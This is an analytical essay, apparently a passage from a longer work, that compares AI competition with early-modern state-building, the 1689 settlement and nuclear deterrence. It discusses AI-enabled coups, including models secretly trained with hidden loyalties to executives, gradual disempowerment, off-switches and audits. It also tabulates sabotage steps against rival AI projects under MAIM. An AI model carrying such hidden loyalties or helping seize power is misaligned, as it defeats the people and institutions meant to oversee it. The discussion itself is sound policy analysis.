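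Some evidence suggests that λ is low, because America's much larger data centres have so far given it a lead of only about three months over the best Chinese open-weight model. With a low λ, the model of war predicts that the leader will be the target. A rival that can steal a model's weights, or train on its answers, gets much of the benefit for a fraction of the cost. This could discourage companies from training expensive models, just as the risk of losing a war discouraged kings from building up their treasuries. But huge data centres are still being built, which suggests that it has not done so yet.

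λ would be higher in contests that depend on the amount of work done, such as defending many networks. If one side had fourteen times the other's compute, the formula would give it a 79% chance of winning at λ = 0.5, 93% at λ = 1 and practically 100% at λ = 3. If AI also speeds up the development of better AI, an early lead in compute could grow, and λ might rise quickly.

Weaker states might then give up, as the model predicts. Their domestic obstacles would differ from those a Polish king faced, and might include residents who object to new power lines, or European Union member states that each want the data centre on their own territory. A country that stopped trying to train leading models would depend on a foreign company's models or on free ones. At present, falling behind in this way is tolerable because anyone can download a capable model, whereas Poland had no similarly easy way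 to copy the Prussian army. It will remain tolerable only if foreign developers keep releasing their models and those models remain good enough for national defence.

Some states might be shut out of advanced AI even if they want to compete, because most countries have to buy the chips from abroad and the supplying countries' governments can refuse to sell. A king, by contrast, could tax his own subjects. But a country with money and access to chips can build a data centre within a few years, while a working tax system took generations. The Dutch Republic is an encouraging precedent for small, rich countries, because its ability to borrow allowed it to hold out against a much larger empire. Several such countries could also share the cost of a data centre.

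Falling behind should also be less final than it was in the eighteenth century. In the model the loser forfeits everything, but Schenoni notes that both winners and losers survive today's wars, with contradictory effects on how states develop. A country that expects to survive defeat has less reason to spend whatever it takes on compute. Schenoni also finds that defeated states are hard to rebuild unless they face a new external threat, so a country that dropped out of the competition might struggle to return.

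The biggest difference is that companies own most of the compute. Governments now buy AI from them much as the emperor bought armies from Wallenstein. War departments eventually replaced military contractors like him because they could pay and supply soldiers themselves. To do the same with AI, a government would have to build its own data centres and attract people to run them, or take control of existing companies by law. Many governments could afford a site like Huawei's at Horinger, but few could afford one fourteen times as large. A government that succeeded would control both the army and the most capable AI, and its citizens would need some way to restrain it.

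## How the centralised state was itself restrained

A king with cannon, a permanent army and salaried tax collectors had less to fear from his nobles and was more dangerous to his subjects. Subjects who managed to limit such a ruler usually did so by withholding something he needed. He relied on merchants for loans, on landowners in the assemblies to grant taxes, and on ordinary men to fill his regiments.

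Rulers tended to keep these bargains only while the need lasted. Medieval kings mostly repaid their debts, but *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) notes that they sometimes turned on a lender once a richer one appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a military order that also acted as bankers.

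Some bargains harmed people who had no part in making them. In 1653 the Elector of Brandenburg, whose heirs became kings of Prussia, got money for an army from an assembly dominated by nobles, and in return confirmed the nobles' power over their peasants. Within a few years he was using the army to collect taxes that the assembly had not approved.

### Parliament takes hold of the money

English kings before 1688 were bad borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan every year. They got their money back in 1628, three years after his death. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on debts of more than £1 million.

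North, an economic historian, and Weingast, a political scientist, treat this as a problem of commitment. A king has some reason to repay, because he may want to borrow again. But kings borrow most in wars, and in a major war a king could lose his throne, so cash now matters more to him than loans in ten years' time. Lenders had little protection from a king who could change the terms on his own authority, so they needed somebody else to have a veto over such changes.

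James II gave the propertied classes a more urgent reason to want one. The Crown had been issuing towns with new charters that let it influence their elections, and only one of the 104 members these towns sent to Parliament in the mid-1680s belonged to the Whig opposition. James then alienated his own supporters, who joined the Whigs in the Glorious Revolution of 1688 to replace him with his daughter Mary and her husband William of Orange, the Dutch leader, who wanted English money for a war against France.

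The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to levy money without Parliament's grant, or "for longer time" than Parliament had granted (British History Online, *An Act declareing the Rights and Liberties of the Subject*). Parliament also won the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. When the government needed another large loan in 1694, it let the lenders incorporate as the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Investors took up the whole loan in about two weeks.

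North and Weingast rest their case on what happened to public borrowing.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on a long-term loan from about that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | Short loans only, at 6–30% |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £5.6 million | £51.4 million | 3% |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3% |

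Lenders supplied far more money and eventually charged lower interest, which suggests they thought the risk had fallen. The restraint also made the state stronger. North and Weingast doubt that England could have beaten France without the loans.

They add that the earlier revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. James II did have one, and the Bill of Rights lists it among his offences, but it didn't save him because several of his senior officers went over to William. Parliament then made any peacetime army depend on its consent. The Mutiny Act of 1689, which let officers punish mutiny and desertion by court martial, ran for only a few months, so the king had to keep asking Parliament to renew it. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012), the political scientist Gary Cox explains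 that under such rules, a king who meant to crush Parliament would have to break the law early on, while his opponents still had time to organise.

### What the critics dispute

Interest rates are the weakest part of this evidence. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved together with Dutch ones. Britain also paid rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. According to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, the economic historian Gregory Clark had already found no break in the rates after 1688 and inferred that property was probably secure long before. The high rates make it hard to argue that lenders quickly rewarded the settlement. They do not prove that lenders distrusted Parliament, since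 the government was borrowing on a new scale during major wars.

Other critics doubt that much of the settlement was new. According to Cox, Pincus and Robinson are among those who think the Bill of Rights mostly repeated old claims, and other historians date the important tax reforms to the Civil War and the decades after it. Cox answers that legal control of taxation is not enough, because many dictatorships today have a legislature that controls taxes on paper. He thinks the decisive change was that Parliament began to grant money for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but William got the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then a year.

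Cox measures the change by asking how much of a king's income Parliament could threaten to cut off. If revenue T expires in n years, the king also has permanent revenue P, and r is the rate at which he discounts the future, then the threat is worth this share of his annual income:

T / [(1 + r)ⁿ × (T + P)].

William's income was about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.7 million as permanent. The other £2.2 million, discounted at 10% for one year, is worth £2.0 million, or 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James.

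Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, then more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. War with France would have pushed taxes up under any constitution, so the rise cannot show how much the new rules contributed. The jump from 7% to 69% is better evidence because it directly measures Parliament's hold over the king.

The settlement gave that hold to people with property. Perhaps one person in twenty could vote, and the excise duties that helped to fund the debt fell on many who could not. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) notes a view among historians that states in early modern Europe had good credit because merchant oligarchies ruled them. The king had to listen to rich men because he needed their money, but most of his subjects had no such influence until a government needed something from them.

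### Mass armies and the vote

On one common view, poorer men also gained bargaining power with the state when governments needed millions of soldiers. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni make part of this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that states replaced mercenaries with conscripts from the late eighteenth century, and that elites tried to make people willing to fight by providing public services, taking less for themselves and teaching the population to think of itself as one nation.

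The era of the mass army is usually dated from the French *levée en masse* of 1793, which called up the whole nation for war. HistoryNet describes the levée as incomplete and temporary, but credits it with the idea behind later mass armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested whether the French Revolution began the era in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They collected army sizes and populations for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and looked for shifts at three dates. They found no significant general rise after 1789. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles developed.

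The researchers argue that railways made larger armies possible by keeping them fed. An army without railways had to live largely off the land it crossed, which is one reason Napoleon's troops moved so fast. They would have starved if they had stayed still. Trains could supply millions of men, and some states put up to 10% of their people in uniform. Longer railway networks were associated with larger armies even after the researchers allowed for population, income and type of government. Nationalism seems to have mattered once the railways were there, perhaps by making men willing to serve. The evidence that missiles led to smaller armies is weaker, because the countries that bought them may have already wanted smaller armies.

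The history of the vote only partly fits the dates given by Onorato and colleagues, who were not studying it. Germany combined conscription with votes for all men from its foundation in 1871. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918. But France adopted universal male suffrage in 1848, before the railway armies, and by then most American states had given white men the vote, although the country had only a tiny army. Mass armies probably strengthened an argument for the vote that people were already making on other grounds.

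Large armies also served autocrats. Russia made almost all men liable for service in 1874 and called up around 15 million in the First World War, while the tsar kept command of the army and could dissolve the elected assembly. Stalin's army was larger still. Rulers can fill an army through fear, patriotism or the need to repel an invader, without giving soldiers a vote. But the tsar still depended on his soldiers. When the Petrograd garrison mutinied in 1917 after orders to fire on crowds, Nicholas II abdicated within days. The soldiers could bring him down by refusing to obey, but they could not decide what replaced him, and within a year Russia had a new dictatorship.

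### Deudney's two dangers

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people's security faces two opposite threats, which correspond to the weakness of the old kingdoms and the strength of the new ones. One is anarchy, in which no authority can stop people or states from attacking one another. The other is hierarchy, in which an authority is strong enough to stop them but is itself unrestrained. Moving from one extreme to the other leaves people no safer.

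Deudney's remedy is a republican order, in which the parts restrain one another. His main example is the early United States. The states joined a union so that they would not fight each other as Europe's kingdoms did, but they divided its powers and kept their own militias so that the centre could not rule them by force. Such an order becomes more urgent as technology makes it easier for people to destroy each other, because anarchy becomes more dangerous and somebody will want to gather more power at the centre. Nuclear weapons increased the dangers of both anarchy and central power, the latter because a president with sole authority to launch them holds a power no king had.

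Deudney and Singh applied the theory to superintelligence in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes much the same two dangers. If superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any rival, a race to build it could provoke an attack by the losing side. The winner's system would also give the people who controlled it more power at home than democratic checks could handle. A race makes this worse because the work has to be quick and secret, which leaves the public out. Both dangers assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption from advocates of racing and do not defend it. Gradual progress shared by several countries would give none of them such an advantage, but it could still change what each government needs from its people.

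### Rulers who no longer need people

Two works from 2025 argue that AI could end the dependence on which the older restraints rested. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a small group, or even one person, seizing a state. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process that nobody need intend, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work in the economy, culture and government.

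Both start from the claim that even dictators rely on other people to carry weapons, run offices and produce wealth. The flight of James II's officers and the mutiny in Petrograd support this, as does the rarity of coups in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to do the same. But the number of people needed can be small. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

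The next premise is that AI will be able to replace those people. By AI, Forethought means systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can do a soldier's job. It says this is well beyond the AI of 2025. The three researchers agree that armies are cautious about handing over weapons, but expect competition between states to weaken that caution, especially in a crisis. A plotter would also not need a fully automated army, for the same reason that a few battalions were once enough.

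*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, takes the war in Ukraine as an early sign, because it has pitted drones against men with rifles. The essay suggests that robots may follow orders that soldiers would refuse, and that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore. This reverses Orwell's argument about muskets. The essay adds that a lone hacker or saboteur might still disrupt large systems, so people would keep some power to resist. But a saboteur can hardly use that power to bargain for a vote, as a regiment or a workforce can.

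A robot army threatens a constitution only if it obeys the wrong person, and Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on systems that put his orders first. Executives at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them and to build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of those successors was installed in military equipment. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to hack the state's weapons or plan a takeover.

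Designers could instead build military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, and in ordinary cases it might do so more reliably than soldiers do. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. A human army splits at such moments because thousands of soldiers decide separately, whereas ten thousand copies of one model would probably all decide the same way.

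The need for tax revenue also restrained the state. Forethought compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens than governments that have to tax them, and the same might be true of a state that could live on taxes from a few AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to the whole relationship between state and citizen. People influence governments by voting, but also because governments need their work and cooperation. The researchers expect votes to count for less when that need disappears.

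Norway is the standard counterexample to the comparison with oil. It found large reserves in 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably because it was already a well-established one. Similarly, rich democracies treat pensioners generously because pensioners vote, even though they neither fight nor do much paid work. Great powers have needed fewer soldiers since about 1970, and the established democracies among them have also not taken votes away from the men they stopped conscripting.

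Ownership, law and elections can therefore outlast the bargain that helped to produce them, at least for decades, but in each of these cases the government still needed many other people. Norway's ministers rely on police and judges who would refuse to help cancel an election, and a pensioner's property is safe because clerks and bailiffs carry out court orders. No country has yet tried to preserve its people's rights when the government needs neither taxpayers nor enforcers. Edward I's treatment of the Jews shows how a ruler may behave towards a group once he can replace it.

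Critics have also questioned whether gradual disempowerment would reach everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose out once their labour has no economic value, but sees little reason why the leaders of the most powerful states and companies should lose power too, if the AI does what they want. The result would be rule by a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. For everyone else, this would differ only slightly from an outcome in which the leaders lost power as well. The difference matters for prevention, because powerful people who expected to lose control themselves would have a reason to stop the process.

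*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That is a real gap, because workers who see their jobs going can still vote and, while employers still need their labour, strike. They could use that leverage to slow the change or win a share of the proceeds. The English had most of a century, from the first quarrels with the Stuarts to 1689, to find an arrangement that worked. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and human institutions would not speed up to match.

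### Safeguards on paper and in force

The proposals against coups try to restore by design the restraint that rulers once faced because they depended on other people. Forethought wants developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Outside auditors would search for such loyalties, with access to the training data and the model's internals. Security measures would have to work even against a company's own chief executive. Governments would buy military AI from several independent developers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

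They also want access to powerful models spread among legislators, courts, auditors and the public, so that nobody has a large lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and proposes distributing data centres and chip production among democratic countries. Open-weight models already spread access to some extent, though they would help less if the leading laboratories pulled further ahead. But a model that helps a parliament watch a president could also help a criminal attack a hospital, so Forethought would restrict the most dangerous abilities to several trusted bodies.

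Kulveit and colleagues address a harder problem, because nobody is plotting to take power. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, keeping humans in charge of important decisions, taxing AI's earnings and sharing out the proceeds, and helping democratic institutions act faster. They admit that a country that did this alone might fall behind others. Fear of falling behind also drove kings to build tax systems, and it will be strongest in the countries where citizens most need these protections.

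By late 2026 the clearest adoption of such restraints for AI was in a company's own rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic says that such seizures used to need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, who could refuse, and that it wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. The document covers the company's general-purpose models but not every specialised one, and Anthropic can rewrite it, a power William III did not have over the Bill of Rights.

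Public rules cover less of the problem. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. The White House has ordered safety audits, which could include checks for hidden loyalties but are not required to. The EU's AI Act exempts systems solely for military use. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not limit how many such weapons one person may command. Congress has passed none of its three main AI bills.

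A legislature could follow the Mutiny Act and authorise military AI for only a year at a time. If Parliament had refused to renew its consent in 1689, the army would have gone unpaid and its soldiers would have deserted. Robots would keep operating after their legal authority lapsed, so the legislature would also need a way to stop them. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch designed to work whatever the AI has learned, though it would restrain a president only if somebody else held it.

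## How nuclear deterrence restrains rivals

Being the first to own a decisive weapon was not enough to let the United States dominate the world. From August 1945 to August 1949 no other country had atomic weapons, yet in those years the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

### The four-year monopoly

The American monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948, and it stored them in pieces that a trained team needed about two days to assemble. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect this to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last,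 naming mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear lead while it lasted. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell's position shifted, but for several years after 1945 he mostly wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow agreed to international control of atomic energy, and he accepted that the West might have to carry out the threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech. A secret policy review had rejected preventive war that spring because the bombs would probably not win it and many Americans would find it repugnant.

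A monopoly on superintelligence might be more complete than the American nuclear monopoly was. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that the first state to build a superintelligence could override its enemies' cyber defences and disable their command systems. The fifty bombs America had in storage could not do this. But a government that believed it had such an advantage would still have to decide to use it, which American leaders did not do in the 1940s.

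### Why surviving weapons deter an attack

A state can deter a nuclear-armed rival if it has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Enough of the state's weapons must survive the attack, and the rival must believe that the state would use them. The state must also be able to detect an attack and identify the attacker.

In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, found that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground at their overseas bases. The survival of nuclear weapons in such an attack became a major concern, and the superpowers later spread their weapons among bombers on alert, missiles in concrete silos and submarines at sea.

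An attacker finds it hard to remove the threat of retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. Each surviving launcher could destroy at least one city, so even a very successful strike would probably end in disaster for the attacker.

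| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100, with a 1% chance that one flaw disables them all | 90% otherwise | 9.9 | 1% |

The last row of the table does not assume that losses are independent. A new sensor might reveal every submarine at once, or an attacker might kill the only people who can order retaliation. A 1% chance of such a shared failure hardly changes the average number of survivors, but it makes a completely successful strike almost 400 times as likely. Nuclear powers therefore worry about their communications and commanders as well as the number of their missiles.

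A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe, because retaliation would not bring back anyone killed in the first attack. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that could pass on a launch order if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. An attacker who knows of such arrangements can't rely on the enemy leaders' death or reluctance to prevent retaliation.

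Missiles make the last two conditions fairly easy to meet. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch, and radar can track the missile's path back to its origin. A bomb hidden in a shipping container would be much harder to trace.

### Close calls and a race without an end

Deterrence between nuclear powers has lasted 77 years, since the first Soviet test, without a nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 46%, and even at 3% a year it would be about 10%. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but cannot show that the risk is small.

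*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) calls it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail in the long run. That is true if the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of nuclear war would never exceed about 18%. The forecast depends on whether governments keep making nuclear war less likely, and they are not obviously doing so now.

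Close calls are better evidence about deterrence than the number of years without nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. One crew member said that the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it, though other accounts are less dramatic.

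On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

In 1962 both leaders feared war enough to compromise, as the theory predicts, but they could not restrain a captain who had no radio contact with them. In 1983 the Soviet Union had plenty of weapons that would have survived a first strike, but its view of the supposed attack was wrong. A commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, attributes the absence of nuclear disaster to luck and narrow margins as well as statecraft.

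Scholars also disagree about whether the arms competition ever became stable. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that it should have, because once each side could destroy the other after being attacked, neither could win a war and extra weapons gave no useful advantage. Washington and Moscow kept building them, which Jervis saw as a failure to act on the logic of their situation.

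Keir Lieber and Daryl Press replied in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that the superpowers understood their situation. A secure arsenal is hard to build, and a rival's new technology can make it insecure again. In an earlier article, they estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened Soviet silo in 1985 and an 80% chance of destroying a similar silo by 2017. With two warheads fired at each silo, the chance rose from 17% to 96% over the same period, if the two succeed or fail independently. Missiles on submarines and trucks are harder to hit, but Lieber and Press think better sensors threaten them too.

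Lieber and Press explain why the arms race continues better than Jervis does, but he better explains why nobody attacked. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy was unwilling to risk an attack that some Soviet missiles might survive. Deterrence seems to require much less than a perfectly secure arsenal. But countries keep competing because they fear their arsenals will become less secure, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Next Nuclear Age* sees no end to this competition.

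The experts who promoted stability also had interests of their own. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson. In Wilson's account, university and think-tank experts gained money and influence under a doctrine of developing weapons without deploying them, which let them argue for arms control while weapons research continued. Their theory could still be right, but their interests are a reason to test it against events instead of relying on their standing.

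### One person's decision

Deterrence makes states with nuclear weapons cautious towards one another, and can leave them freer to act against states without them. When Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, the United States stayed out partly to avoid a war between nuclear powers. Fear of nuclear war also helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022.

The citizens of a nuclear-armed state have no say in deterrence either. In the United States, only the president may decide to launch nuclear weapons, a rule that began as a restraint on generals. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after the bombing of Nagasaki, military leaders planned to drop a third bomb on 19 August 1945. When President Truman learned of the plan, he told them not to use another without his explicit approval.

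Letting one person quickly order a nuclear strike suits deterrence, because missiles can cross the world in half an hour, but it also leaves everyone dependent on that person's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* mentions Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and erratic behaviour before he resigned. It also describes how, after the 1981 attempt to assassinate Ronald Reagan, hospital staff threw away his clothes and the card carrying his nuclear codes, which the FBI recovered from a hospital bin.

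Gibbons compares the US president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons with the power of the heads of leading AI companies. A single chief executive may decide to release a model that could eventually help others do great harm, although the executive could not kill millions of people in half an hour, as a president could. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

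The comparison with nuclear deterrence is less useful for deciding how to restrain an AI company's chief executive. A president who orders a nuclear attack can expect retaliation against the United States. An AI company faces no such threat, and the harm from a model may come months after its release, through users the company doesn't know. However, boards, regulators and courts can overrule a chief executive, and they usually have more time to do so than the half hour available in a nuclear crisis.

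Commanders of AI-run forces might resist any similar check on their own orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, expects them to welcome nuclear-style safeguards against hackers and forged orders, because these protect their control. Requiring a second person to approve an order would weaken that control, and the commander usually has to agree to the requirement.

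### What AI could do to the nuclear balance

AI might produce the breakthrough that Lieber and Press describe. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI finds every missile submarine, and of defences that stop every missile. In the calculation above, either would be a shared failure affecting many launchers at once. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

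Even if Fearon is right, a crisis could become more dangerous, because fear of losing its arsenal would be enough to give a government a reason to fire early. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries about more ordinary uses of AI. The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are adding AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process information faster. Kimball expects this to leave less time for judgement, and warns that leaders under stress may trust confident-sounding AI output over their own doubts. If a system is nearly always right, a later officer might have less reason to distrust it than Petrov had to distrust his computer.

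Kimball also fears that AI-planned attacks could hit sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. He says India struck such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Deterrence did not prevent that attack, but it may be part of the reason Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Governments seem less likely to hand the launch decision itself to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that they will keep that decision, and argues that the danger comes from arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power will keep it. They note that automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and cite the Dead Hand as a precedent.

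At a meeting in Rome in July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Kimball supports keeping a human in the loop but thinks this principle is not enough, because governments have not agreed on what it means in practice. He suggests building automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

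### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state would try to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project.

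Hendrycks and his two co-authors argue that rivals would have two reasons to sabotage a state's superintelligence project rather than wait. A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten their survival, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. The three expect sabotage to start small and become more violent only if milder methods failed.

| Step | Example |
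|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages or hacking its scientists' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting the training process or making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Bombing the data centre or its power supply |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

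MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in two ways that affect whether the nuclear precedent applies to AI. It depends on AI projects being unable to survive an attack, while nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can. It also requires a state to strike first, against a rival that has attacked nobody, instead of promising to retaliate. This makes MAIM closer to the preventive war that American leaders rejected in 1950 than to deterrence.

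Governments have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not act. The leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, so attacking their data centres would be much more dangerous than attacking an Iraqi reactor.

The Cuban missile crisis is a closer precedent. Kennedy used a naval blockade and the threat of an attack to stop a nuclear-armed rival from completing a deployment that would have changed the balance of power. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Such a threat can therefore work, though this one brought the two sides close to nuclear war.

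### Would the threat hold?

MAIM works only if governments believe that superintelligence is possible and decisive, and that their rivals believe it too. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds it strange to assume this by default. He points out that North Korea and others built nuclear weapons because they correctly guessed nobody would do enough to stop them. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. They accept that clear evidence of runaway progress could change this.

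Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and want governments to say in advance what steps they would take. That would help, but a government can easily make a threat it doesn't intend to carry out. American presidents backed their nuclear threats with years of alliances, exercises and deployed forces, while no government has yet shown publicly that it would attack a data centre to stop a training run.

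A very large data centre is easy to see from space. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spies could learn what satellites can't show, since a flaw in office messaging software or a phone would let them penetrate most companies. Zvi replies that nobody is currently trying very hard to hide. A determined government could scatter its work among smaller sites, though this would be less efficient. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

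Satellite images allowed only a rough estimate of the number of chips at Horinger, and they cannot show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site's operators were keeping their promises without revealing their secrets. The paper calls this speculative.

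In 1962 American aircraft photographed missile sites in Cuba that were easy to recognise, but it is much less clear when an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors, and they distinguish this from AI that merely assists human researchers. But AI's share of the research can rise a little each month without ever giving rivals an obvious moment to act. According to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research.

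*Superintelligence Strategy* calls defining thresholds a "wicked problem", one that needs constant attention and has no final solution. The nuclear powers also lived with unclear limits, such as how much conventional fighting would provoke a nuclear response, though they agreed on what a nuclear explosion was.

Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival that thought it had a year to respond would then have about five weeks to notice the change, agree on what it meant and act. They propose preparing cyberattacks in advance and disabling a project well before it is finished. But acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, which makes it harder to set a threshold for an attack.

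Zvi doubts that sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, AI systems will increasingly check one another's work, and a delay of a few months might not be worth the risk. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, supports him to some extent. The computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching.

An AI project spread across ten data centres would be harder to stop than one at a single site, because a saboteur would need ten successful attacks. If each attack independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping all ten would be only 35%. A flaw in software that all ten shared would make sabotage easier, just as a shared flaw endangers a nuclear arsenal.

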